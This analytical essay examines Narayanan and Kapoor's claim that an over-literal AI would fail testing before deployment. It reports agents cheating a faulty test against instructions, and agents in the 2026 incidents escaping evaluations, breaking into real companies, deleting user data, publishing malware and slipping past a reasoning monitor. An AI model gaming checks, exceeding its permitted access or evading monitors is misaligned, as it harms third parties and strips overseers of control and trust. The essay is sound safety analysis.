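# Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a catastrophically literal AI would fail testing before deployment

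## The claim and its four premises

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay on the future of artificial intelligence by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan, a professor, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they reject the picture of it as something like a separate species, autonomous and possibly superintelligent. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, because firms, habits and laws change slowly even if AI improves quickly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published five months later, reduces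 the thesis to the causal claim that AI's benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which leaves many points along the way to intervene.

Narayanan and Kapoor address an old worry about advanced AI, that a powerful system will carry out the words of a command while ignoring what the person plainly meant. Such a system could in principle do enormous harm without anybody wishing it. They answer that it would fail at small jobs first, so no organisation would trust it with the power to do that harm. They give this answer two short paragraphs in a very long essay, and they warn readers that they are stating a worldview, not meeting objections point by point. This leaves much of the reasoning for the reader to fill in.

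### The paperclip story and the reply

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry through a thought experiment, the paperclip maximizer. In their version, an AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and takes it literally. It works out that power, influence and control of the world's resources would help, so it pursues them. Once nothing can stop it, it turns everything into paperclips, including what people need to stay alive. They treat this as a story about a misinterpreted command, and their reply depends on that reading, though others are possible.

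Narayanan and Kapoor write that the fear of a catastrophically literal AI relies on "dubious assumptions about how technology is deployed in the real world". They argue that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake long before anyone gives it access to consequential decisions. "Any system that interprets commands over-literally or lacks common sense", they write, "would fail these earlier tests."

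Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the claim with a robot whose owner asks it to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". An over-literal robot might ignore traffic laws on the way, or try to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down at once and its makers would redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology" and deny that luck has anything to do with it.

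The claim depends largely on how organisations behave, which can be checked. It assumes staged access, meaning that organisations give a system more consequential work only after it has done less consequential work reliably. An over-literal AI would fail at the less consequential work, so it would never be given anything more consequential. The claim allows that engineers could build such an AI, and it doesn't require that a very capable AI would understand what people want.

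The claim is also a strong one. Elsewhere in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, the middle of the range of futures they think likely. Here they make a claim about "any system", and a single exception would be enough for a catastrophe.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Order.** Organisations give a system access to consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical contexts.
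2. **Detection.** An over-literal system fails in those less critical contexts, and people notice.
3. **Response.** The people who notice shut the system down and redesign it.
4. **Transfer.** A system that behaves well when little is at stake will also behave well when a great deal is at stake.

**Conclusion.** No over-literal system gets to make decisions through which it could cause a catastrophe.

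Narayanan and Kapoor state the order, detection and response premises more or less outright. They never state the transfer premise, which is that a system that does not act over-literally at low stakes will not do so at high stakes either. Their argument needs this premise, though that is easy to miss because the word "any" seems to make it unnecessary. The other three premises together imply that no system that has reached consequential work acts over-literally at low stakes, because somebody would have noticed and pulled a system that did. But the catastrophe comes from over-literal action at high stakes, and ruling that out also requires the transfer premise.

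How much the transfer premise matters depends on whether over-literalness is a fixed trait that shows up in every task. If it is, the premise is safe to assume. But if a system can interpret instructions sensibly when shopping and too literally when managing a power grid, the claim depends mostly on that premise.

Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "increasingly consequential situations" makes this premise easier to accept, because it suggests that the stakes rise in steps, with a new test at each one. Each pass then has to predict behaviour only one step up. A robot that shops sensibly might go on to order stock for one store, and later for a whole chain. But no earlier test can have covered the level where a mistake is a catastrophe, at least not with the real stakes in place, so the pass at the level below has to be trustworthy by itself.

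Other parts of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay support the order premise. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most still relied on simple, decades-old types of statistical model. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this lag largely to safety, and they predict that adoption will stay slow wherever errors have serious consequences, though they also mention products whose obvious faults testers missed. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

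Narayanan and Kapoor's own discussion of accidents exposes a gap in the order premise. They consider an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) that "escapes" from some inconspicuous company and copies itself, and they class this as a misalignment risk. But the order premise covers only access that somebody grants, so caution about granting it doesn't address an agent that takes access by escaping.

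The store robot's failure is about as easy to detect as any, because theft has a victim who complains. Narayanan and Kapoor's second example is a game-playing agent that was supposed to race a boat but learned to circle one area forever, hitting the same targets for points and never finishing the race. This is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or grading without doing the intended task. They say it is notorious when developers train a system by trial and error to maximise a single score over a long period. They think agents of this design will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the open-ended real world. The boat agent's uselessness, rather than a victim's complaint, reveals the failure. That is a decent reason to expect detection when the literal and useful readings of a task diverge early, but a weaker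 one when a system does the useful thing nearly all the time.

The response premise is about incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to provide most of the incentive, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and regulation to fill the gaps. They admit an exception for a company so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort. Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. They rightly take this as a reason to prevent such concentration of power, but it is also a case where shutdown comes too late. Any redesign also has to remove the fault. A redesign that only stops the fault from appearing in the next test would satisfy the wording of the response premise but undermine the transfer premise.

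### What the claim covers

Narayanan and Kapoor count ordinary use as testing, along with laboratory evaluations before release. When the store robot fails on the road and in the shop, it has failed an earlier test. This fits their general distrust of benchmarks, the standardised tests on which AI developers compare models. They think the only sure way to learn whether an application is useful is to build it and try it with professionals in realistic conditions. A model that passes every laboratory test and then fails badly in a small business therefore doesn't refute their claim, which is that an over-literal AI would never reach deployment in consequential work. This broader meaning of testing allows some failures to happen to real people, so the argument holds only while the early uses really are low-stakes.

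Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 per cent. That figure reflected their uncertainty about whether the asteroid was already on course to hit, and further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, more observation will probably not settle that figure, because the future itself is open.

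Narayanan and Kapoor rate catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss, but they do not call it impossible. A speculative risk in their sense is not necessarily small, since nobody could know whether the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth before the measurements came in. The paperclip passage illustrates that the case for a risk above zero rests on assumptions that may or may not hold for the systems people actually build. The store robot example does not prove that AI is safe, although the phrase "any system would fail" makes it easy to read that way.

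A deceptively aligned system would pass tests on purpose. It would appear aligned under test, or while weak, and act on other goals later. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this possibility straight after the store robot, as a more sophisticated version of the worry, and concede that leading models have already shown some deception. They class deceptive alignment as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", for developers to deal with before release and throughout use. This reply is separate from their claim about failing earlier tests, which they apply to systems that blunder openly and do not extend to systems that hide their goals.

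### Misalignment, and why the main defence lies elsewhere

Literalness is prominent in the essay partly because of how Narayanan and Kapoor define misalignment. They define a misaligned AI as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user. They distinguish this from misuse, where the user means harm, and from accidents, where the system fails to work as its designers intended. In misalignment, nobody means harm and the system follows its design or command, but the design or command did not capture what the person wanted, because it is hard to specify an objective completely and correctly. It is misuse if a thief sends the store robot to rob the till, an accident if the robot's brakes fail on the way, and misalignment if it speeds because its owner said "as quickly as possible".

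On this account, an over-literal AI is close to the standard case. If developers specified the right goal but the system learned the wrong one in training, it would fit the definition, because it acts against their intent, but not the accompanying explanation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's primary defence against misalignment is also not testing but protections outside the AI model, such as limited permissions, monitoring and hardened infrastructure. Their reasoning starts from misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, a fraud that lures the reader to a malicious page, because it never sees the malicious part. A model that refused all such requests would be useless for honest work. Mail filters and browser warnings are better defences. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this argument in 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake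 Oil, their newsletter at the time, but they added that it applies "less strongly" to other failures, including accidents and reward hacking.

The caveat applies here because an over-literal AI is much closer to reward hacking than to phishing. The store robot can see the shop, the till and the shopkeeper, and it steals anyway, so the missing-context argument does not apply very well to misalignment. But a spending limit or a locked-down server still stops a harmful action, whether a criminal or a malfunctioning program is behind it.

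Narayanan and Kapoor also make a broader argument about a chain that runs from rising capability to power (the ability to change one's surroundings), and from power to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. In their view, people who fear superintelligence have given up on keeping very capable AI from gaining power, and so try to make powerful AI benign. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power. They list methods that engineers already use, including "least privilege" (a system gets only the access its task needs), circuit breakers that halt operations past a safety threshold, and designs that keep actions reversible. They had expressed a similar preference before the essay, in their 2024 book. Timothy B. Lee, summarising the book in Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, reported that they would rather regulate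 the laboratory components needed to engineer viruses than rely on alignment research for a hypothetical future superintelligence.

Even if the transfer premise fails, these defences could preserve Narayanan and Kapoor's wider position on catastrophe, though not the paperclip passage's claim about earlier tests. A system that passed every early test might later do something monstrous by taking its orders literally, but its permissions would still limit what it could reach.

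Their critics doubt that the outer defences would hold. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes the thesis that control without alignment is sufficient. The group also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Its description of the disagreement is roughly right, but it makes Narayanan and Kapoor sound more dismissive of alignment than they are. They credit alignment with reducing harmful outputs and making language models commercially usable, and in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still count it as one part of a broad portfolio of defences.

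## Whether the paperclip argument depends on literalism

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is strongest if the paperclip maximizer misreads an order. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writers most closely associated with the thought experiment, worried more about a machine that understands people well and pursues something else. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about earlier tests is weaker against such a machine, because a trial errand exposes a misreading much more reliably than it exposes a wrong goal.

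### Three faults on one errand

People use "too literal" loosely enough to cover three different faults. The store robot could have any of them.

In the simplest case, the robot misunderstands the request. It doesn't know that its owner still expects it to obey traffic laws and pay, so it takes the paperclips without paying on its first trip. It fails at other jobs for the same reason, since nearly every request leaves most of its conditions unsaid. Narayanan and Kapoor describe roughly this robot, and they are right that it would fail quickly.

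A robot with a bad objective could explain, if asked, that its owner wouldn't want it to steal. But its makers trained it to minimise the time between order and delivery, and it acts on that objective. It steals when theft is faster, and pays when a scuffle with a guard at the door would add ten minutes. A trial errand reveals this fault only if cheating happens to save time during the trial.

A robot can also learn a goal that nobody specified. Suppose that every successful delivery in training ended at the charging dock, and the robot came to pursue reaching the dock instead of delivering. If the dock opens only after a delivery, the robot runs every errand properly and its owner sees nothing wrong. Leaving the dock open would reveal the fault harmlessly, because the robot would stay there. So a simple test can catch an unintended goal, but the tester has to find a situation where the intended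 and unintended goals lead to different behavior, probably without knowing what the unintended goal is. This robot isn't over-literal, because it follows neither the owner's words nor the owner's meaning.

### What Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Such a machine would understand ordinary instructions. The paper first uses paperclips as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal, to show that artificial minds need not share human motives. Later, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a goal system and produce a machine with the same paperclip goal. Neither passage involves a request for paperclips that the machine could take too literally.

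Bostrom thought a superintelligence could solve the problem of literalism by helping people work out "the real intention of our request". That works only if the machine's top goal is to help. If the goal is wrong, better understanding won't correct it, because an agent judges every option by its current goal, including the option of changing that goal. A paperclip maximizer that worked out what its programmers had wanted would still not adopt their goal, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips.

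Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, discusses the bad objective as "perverse instantiation", in which the AI does what people ask, but in a destructive way they didn't foresee. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and manipulates their facial muscles. According to the guide, an AI that clever would know what they meant, but its goal is to make them smile.

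The guide lists the paperclip maximizer under a different heading, "infrastructure profusion", where an AI diverts most resources into the means of pursuing its goal. Careful wording helps less here than one might expect, because an AI that wants exactly a million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, and if it values nothing else, further checking is always worth more than stopping. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals* applies this to an example from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, much like the store robot's errand, in which a superintelligence's sole goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow argues that it has no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the milk. The reply is that it would deliver the milk first, then turn the Earth into computing hardware to confirm the delivery. A fixed deadline, such as ten minutes, mostly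 removes the problem.

On that account, the robot does the errand perfectly and the trouble starts afterwards. But a weaker robot with the same fault would presumably keep counting the paperclips again and again, and its owner would notice. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, at least where the weaker robot comes before the stronger one.

AI-risk writers use the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care" to say that a machine can understand what people mean without being motivated to do it. Telling the genie to do what people mean works only if its makers have already got it to care about what people mean, and they can't rely on its help with that. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* extends the worry to the off switch. Its imaginary wish machine gives a hugely negative score to any future in which the user presses a Regret Button. A burning beam crushes the user as they reach for the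 button, and because they never press it, the score stays high.

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has moved the example further from literalism. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, credits him with the first mention, on a mailing list. Many readers thought the story was about an AI ordered to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an unintended goal. People aim for something else, and the AI's internal processes settle on a target that looks arbitrary to humans. The new name reflects this by referring to tiny molecular squiggles, which no one would order an AI to make.

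The formal definition fits his account. In Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, the agent picks whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips, and its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. The definition involves no command that the agent could misread. According to a note beneath it, "paperclips" can stand for any goal that fails to capture human preferences.

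Yudkowsky's account is retrospective, though, and his other images have sometimes suggested literalism. Conn (2016), in *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*, reported him comparing AI run amok to the overeager broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life, which is following an order. Bostrom also warned people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it".

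### The version that Narayanan and Kapoor answer

The popular version of the paperclip argument depends on literalism. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the danger comes from a powerful agent that "lacks common sense". Narayanan and Kapoor use almost the same words for the system that would fail its earlier tests. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* describes a superintelligence with poorly defined goals that "might not realize" the harm it is doing. According to *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, Yudkowsky regrets his original formulation because it led to the version most people now hear. Narayanan and Kapoor answered a version of the argument that many people have actually encountered, and they answered it well.

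They also have a better case against the original argument than the store robot example suggests. In Bostrom's picture, programmers choose the goal first and the machine becomes wise later, too late for its wisdom to affect the choice. Language models develop in a different order. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that today's AIs learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they have to grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. Developers can then train a model to be helpful without first writing a formula for helpfulness. As the same essay concedes, the model could still understand the concept without being motivated by it, but developers no longer have to specify a goal to a machine that understands nothing.

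They do still use crude scores, however, wherever a score is cheap and a judgement is expensive. The bad objective survives there.

### The boat that scored without racing

The boat-racing agent in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which circled for points instead of finishing, is a clear example of a bad objective. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full race earns 1,000 points and one circuit of a cluster of targets earns 50. The circling boat matches the score for a full race after 20 circuits and stays ahead for the rest of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor single out training on one score over a long period because the longer the period, the more a small repeatable gain is worth compared with finishing.

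The agent had no instruction to misinterpret, so a better grasp of English would not have changed its behavior. The fault was visible on the screen, but a tester who read only the score would have thought the agent was excellent. A test therefore exposes a bad objective when the tester checks something other than that objective.

Narayanan and Kapoor give little argument for their view that such agents will be more useless than dangerous in the real world, but the view has some merit. An agent that has found an endless supply of points in one corner of the map has no obvious reason to take over the rest. It would need to plan far enough ahead to anticipate the risk of losing its supply, and be capable enough to act on that risk.

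The counterargument is that a wrong goal needn't make a system incompetent. *Superintelligence 12* illustrates this with satellite navigation. A device that an engineer has wired wrongly probably won't work, but a working device given the wrong address will guide the car efficiently to the wrong place. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is plausible for an agent that starts from nothing and learns from a single score, but less so for a language model that already has broad skills before anyone trains it to pass tests.

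### Cheating against the letter of the instructions

Experiments on current models can directly test whether understanding language removes the bad objective. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions before each one. The agents received programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told them not to bypass the tests or write special cases for the test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer.

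Seven per cent of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, where an automatic check marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

These agents violated both the wording and the intent of their instructions, which explicitly prohibited the trick they used to pass the checker. An overly literal agent would have obeyed that prohibition, so excessive literalism does not explain their behavior.

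The agents may have cheated partly because they misunderstood, taking the "accepted" label to mean that nobody cared about the rule. Vaid found good evidence for this. Telling lone agents in one added sentence that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. Some agents cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the agents also learned a working method from the record. A bad objective fits this better than a misunderstanding does, though the experiments did not examine what each model's training had rewarded.

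The cheating also carried over to new work. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

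The results are fairly encouraging for the detection premise. If an agent working alone has an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating on each attempt, a tester who runs 50 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97 per cent, of seeing it cheat at least once. But the tester would badly underestimate the problem, since an agent that cheats occasionally when alone may cheat nearly every time in a team. Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this, and recommends evaluations in which agents can see one another's graded work.

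The fault is not inevitable in a capable model either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the test would accept, and Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may be part of the reason. This somewhat supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that developers can redesign a misbehaving system. But every agent that cheated ran on a model that its developer had already released. Reward hacking was a well-known fault by then, and finding it had not kept those models out of use.

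## Whether testing comes before consequential access

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that organisations are slow to hand dangerous work over to AI. Car companies couldn't let their software learn by crashing, so they used the data from each round of driving to prepare for a slightly more ambitious one, and the process took over two decades. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours because losing a game of chess harms no one.

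Narayanan and Kapoor compare four self-driving car companies in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and fell behind, and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Critics often accuse Tesla of using its customers as testers. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, and they leave open how it will fare. They think safety helped cause commercial success among these companies.

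Four companies are a small sample, and only Waymo is a clear example of the order premise. The other three took bigger risks on public roads. The comparison is better evidence for the response premise, since Cruise and Uber both faced consequences for the risks they took. But it comes from an industry in which punishment is unusually easy, because a crash has a victim and an identifiable manufacturer, and a regulator can revoke a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point when they discuss social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product. Social media companies arguably neglected safety, and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. So by their own account, staged access depends on the industry, which is a weaker claim than calling it a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology.

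### Faults that testers missed

The same essay includes some cases that are awkward for the claim. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That input is an excellent predictor in old records, because it means a doctor has already spotted the illness, but it is no help on a ward, where the tool is supposed to warn doctors before they spot it themselves.

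Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why adoption is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. Testers can't anticipate every condition that a complex model will meet, so sensible institutions wait. That may well explain why hospitals became careful, but the hospitals in the example hadn't waited. They gave the tool consequential work after it had passed a bad test. Strictly speaking, the order premise still holds, because the test came first. The case does count against the detection premise, at least as a claim about "any system", though the fault was a statistical blunder unrelated to literalism, doctors still made the decisions, and the failure did come to light.

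Two other cases involved less serious work. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that these applications were "fortunately" not very consequential. That is hard to reconcile with the paperclip passage, where they deny that luck is involved.

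On a charitable reading, companies skimp on testing chatbots because so little is at stake, and would take more care over a power grid. If so, the public did the testing, the faults appeared where they could do little damage, and events went roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor's claim predicts. But this reading assumes that a company can tell in advance which of its products are low-stakes, and the stakes of a general-purpose chatbot depend on what people decide to use it for.

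### Adopters who don't wait

The AI Futures Project bases its main rebuttal on this point. Its members think Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without the meetings, contract and staff training involved when a hospital buys a sepsis tool. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Much of this use bypasses institutions, and some of it breaks company policy. The order premise concerns the point at which an organisation decides to grant access, and often there is no such point.

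This is a good objection. A doctor who asks for a second opinion can ignore it, and influencing a decision is much less dangerous than being able to carry it out. But Narayanan and Kapoor can't rely on this heavily, because they warn that a person who has to approve every action of an AI tends to end up approving them without scrutiny.

The AI Futures Project also points to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In July 2025 its developer, xAI, released an update that the group describes as untested. Grok declared itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. After this very public but low-stakes failure, xAI briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. At around the same time, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. It isn't clear from the contracts what work the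 models were given, but the failure didn't disqualify xAI as a military supplier.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI labs, governments and militaries. Labs face little regulation and start using their newest models almost immediately, including for AI research. In one survey the group cites, 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude the military from their analysis, so nothing that happens there can refute their claim. This is a fair limit for an essay, but it leaves out one of the places where premature access would do the most harm.

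In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later critic, oliviahelens, answers the passage about earlier tests by arguing that AI already has access to consequential decisions. The US armed forces use it widely, and the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's most advanced model for "all lawful purposes". Labs in a race also have a reason to keep building models that make mistakes if that lets them move faster.

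Access alone is not a counterexample, however, because a system may have earned it by passing tests. A counterexample would be a case where an organisation gave consequential work to a system that had failed testing or had not been properly tested. The Pentagon's request is a reason to expect such cases, because it shows how much a powerful customer wants access, but it isn't one itself, and Grok comes closer.

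### Agents that broke out of their tests

The hardest cases for the premise that testing comes before consequential access came from the labs' own testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. OpenAI described the target as secret information that the model could use to cheat, which makes this another case of reward hacking, this time with an outside company as the victim.

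In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four similar cases involving its Claude models. Each began as an exercise in which the model received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they entered real systems. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the exercise covered.

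That omission makes one of the cases similar to the store robot example. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. It then downloaded user data and deleted records. Nobody had ruled this out, just as nobody had told the robot to obey traffic laws. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

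Claude Mythos 5 is harder to describe as over-literal. It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly stating in its written reasoning that everything around it was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic reran the episode with more signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes this behavior to a mixture of biased reasoning, in which the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish the task. A third model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that its target was real, though in most reruns it carried on.

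This evidence partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. The recklessness appeared in evaluations, which are meant to find faults. Anthropic's models stuck to the exercises they had been given, never tried to hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. A company that reads the transcripts can learn that its model is capable of recklessness before anyone puts it in charge of a power grid.

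But the evaluations themselves caused the damage. To measure how well a model can hack, testers normally switch off the safeguards that restrain it when customers use it. In the argument from staged access, the first stage is the safest, like an errand to the shop. In tests of hacking ability, though, the model has unusual freedom at the first stage, and only the isolation of the test environment keeps the test safe. The order premise also covers only access that someone grants, and nobody at the labs chose to grant access to other companies' systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the actions.

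Testing can keep a system away from consequential work only if someone notices when the system fails, and noticing also took longer than the store robot example would suggest. One of Anthropic's cases involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August, when Opus 4.6 was already an older model. In a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, the company found nothing else as serious. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, and was already investigating when OpenAI, which had separately noticed the unusual activity, got in touch.

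### What the labs did next

In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, the store robot's owner shuts it down immediately. OpenAI had at least two warnings about its agents before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the company's technical report, in May agents used a piece of internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July agents compromised the same software and caused an outage. Whatever OpenAI did about these incidents, it wasn't enough to prevent the break-in.

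The public learned about this slowly. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) date OpenAI's first, partial disclosure to the end of July in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The company published its full findings on August 26, alongside reports by two independent research firms (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In another incident, agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about it for months without disclosing it. Secrecy matters because Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers and regulators to supply much of the pressure for a redesign, and neither group can react to a failure it hasn't heard about.

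Verma (2026) writes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the labs quickly tightened their controls after the summer's incidents. Anthropic added tests for these particular faults, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution. It also extended its monitoring, hardened its test environments and set conditions for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards.

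Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 episode. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is real progress, although a 30 per cent rate would still be unacceptable in ordinary use. Anthropic built the scenario to provoke the fault, so these are not rates for ordinary tasks. The company couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it found that more alignment training reduced it, which is some evidence that the redesign affects the fault and not just the results of one test.

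Anthropic doesn't regard the problem as solved. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It now tests for that, but thinks other gaps probably remain. It also expects monitoring to become harder as models advance.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts this kind of redesign after a failure. But Anthropic could design its new tests only for faults it already knew about, and it learned how serious these were after its models had entered other organisations' systems.

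### Control without alignment

Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the summer's events in a September essay. It is mainly about control, their term for external limits and monitoring, which they already preferred to alignment in 2025. They agree with security professionals that OpenAI failed to protect itself adequately, and they say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They don't think the problem is solved, because agents will become more capable. They want more research on control, better tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They expect additional money to do more good in control than in alignment. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

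In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that when they made their 2025 argument, they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and evaluating models, and were "too confident" that companies would take basic control precautions. They also admit that they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast its hacking skills could improve.

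The admission about precautions weakens the order premise most. If some of the most advanced AI developers skip basic precautions, outsiders have to demand staged caution from them. Kapoor and Narayanan now propose to do that through liability and standards for how companies govern themselves. These proposals are sensible, but in 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan presented this caution as a fact about how organisations behave.

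Narayanan and Kapoor argue that events support their continuity hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction to fairly small harms was fierce. The incidents of 2026 fit the hypothesis well, but it is a weaker claim than the one about earlier tests, since it requires only some warning before a catastrophe, whether or not a planned test provides it.

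The AI Futures Project doubts that control can keep working as AI improves. Its members value control while AI is close to human level, because it allows time to find something better. To explain why it would eventually fail, they borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides hackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. A good password is enough to stop everyone else, but an organisation that expects to face Mossad also has to worry that its own employees are spies, which no password policy can rule out. In this analogy the AI is like an employee, and alignment means making sure it isn't a spy.

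So far, the evidence mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three it studied in depth. But one result counts against them. When Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to evade oversight, and a more capable model that did try would presumably succeed more often.

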